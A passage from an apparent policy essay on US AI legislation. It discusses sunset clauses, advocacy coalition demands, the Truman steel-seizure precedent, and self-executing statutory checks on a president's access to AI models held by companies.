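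Supporters of binding rules do not always address this danger. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Senate leaders for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government (ARI 2026). Their minimum demands did not include court review or expiry dates.

Leaving the law unclear does not prevent the state from intervening, however, since officials restricted two models in June without a new statute. It may also entrench the largest companies. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a framework shared only with those companies could let them capture their regulator. More than two dozen organisations supported the letter, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A drafter can reduce the risk from a new power by making the power itself expire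 after, say, three years, which neither House bill does. Congress would then have to vote again after seeing how officials had used it.

#### A president might ignore it

A statute cannot physically stop a president, and courts sometimes find a violation without undoing it. For example, the inspectors general whom Trump unlawfully dismissed in 2025 did not get their jobs back.

Presidents usually need other people to carry out their orders, and those people weigh the legal risks. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and declined, and Truman returned the mills. A company could more easily refuse an unlawful demand for a model if a statute had already made the demand unenforceable and protected the company from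 punishment.

The most reliable clauses would take effect without anyone having to win a lawsuit. For example, a company's duty to provide a model could end automatically unless the legislature confirmed within three days that it had received notice. A president who skipped the notice would lose access if the model still ran on the company's servers, but the company could not switch off a copy of the weights held by an agency.
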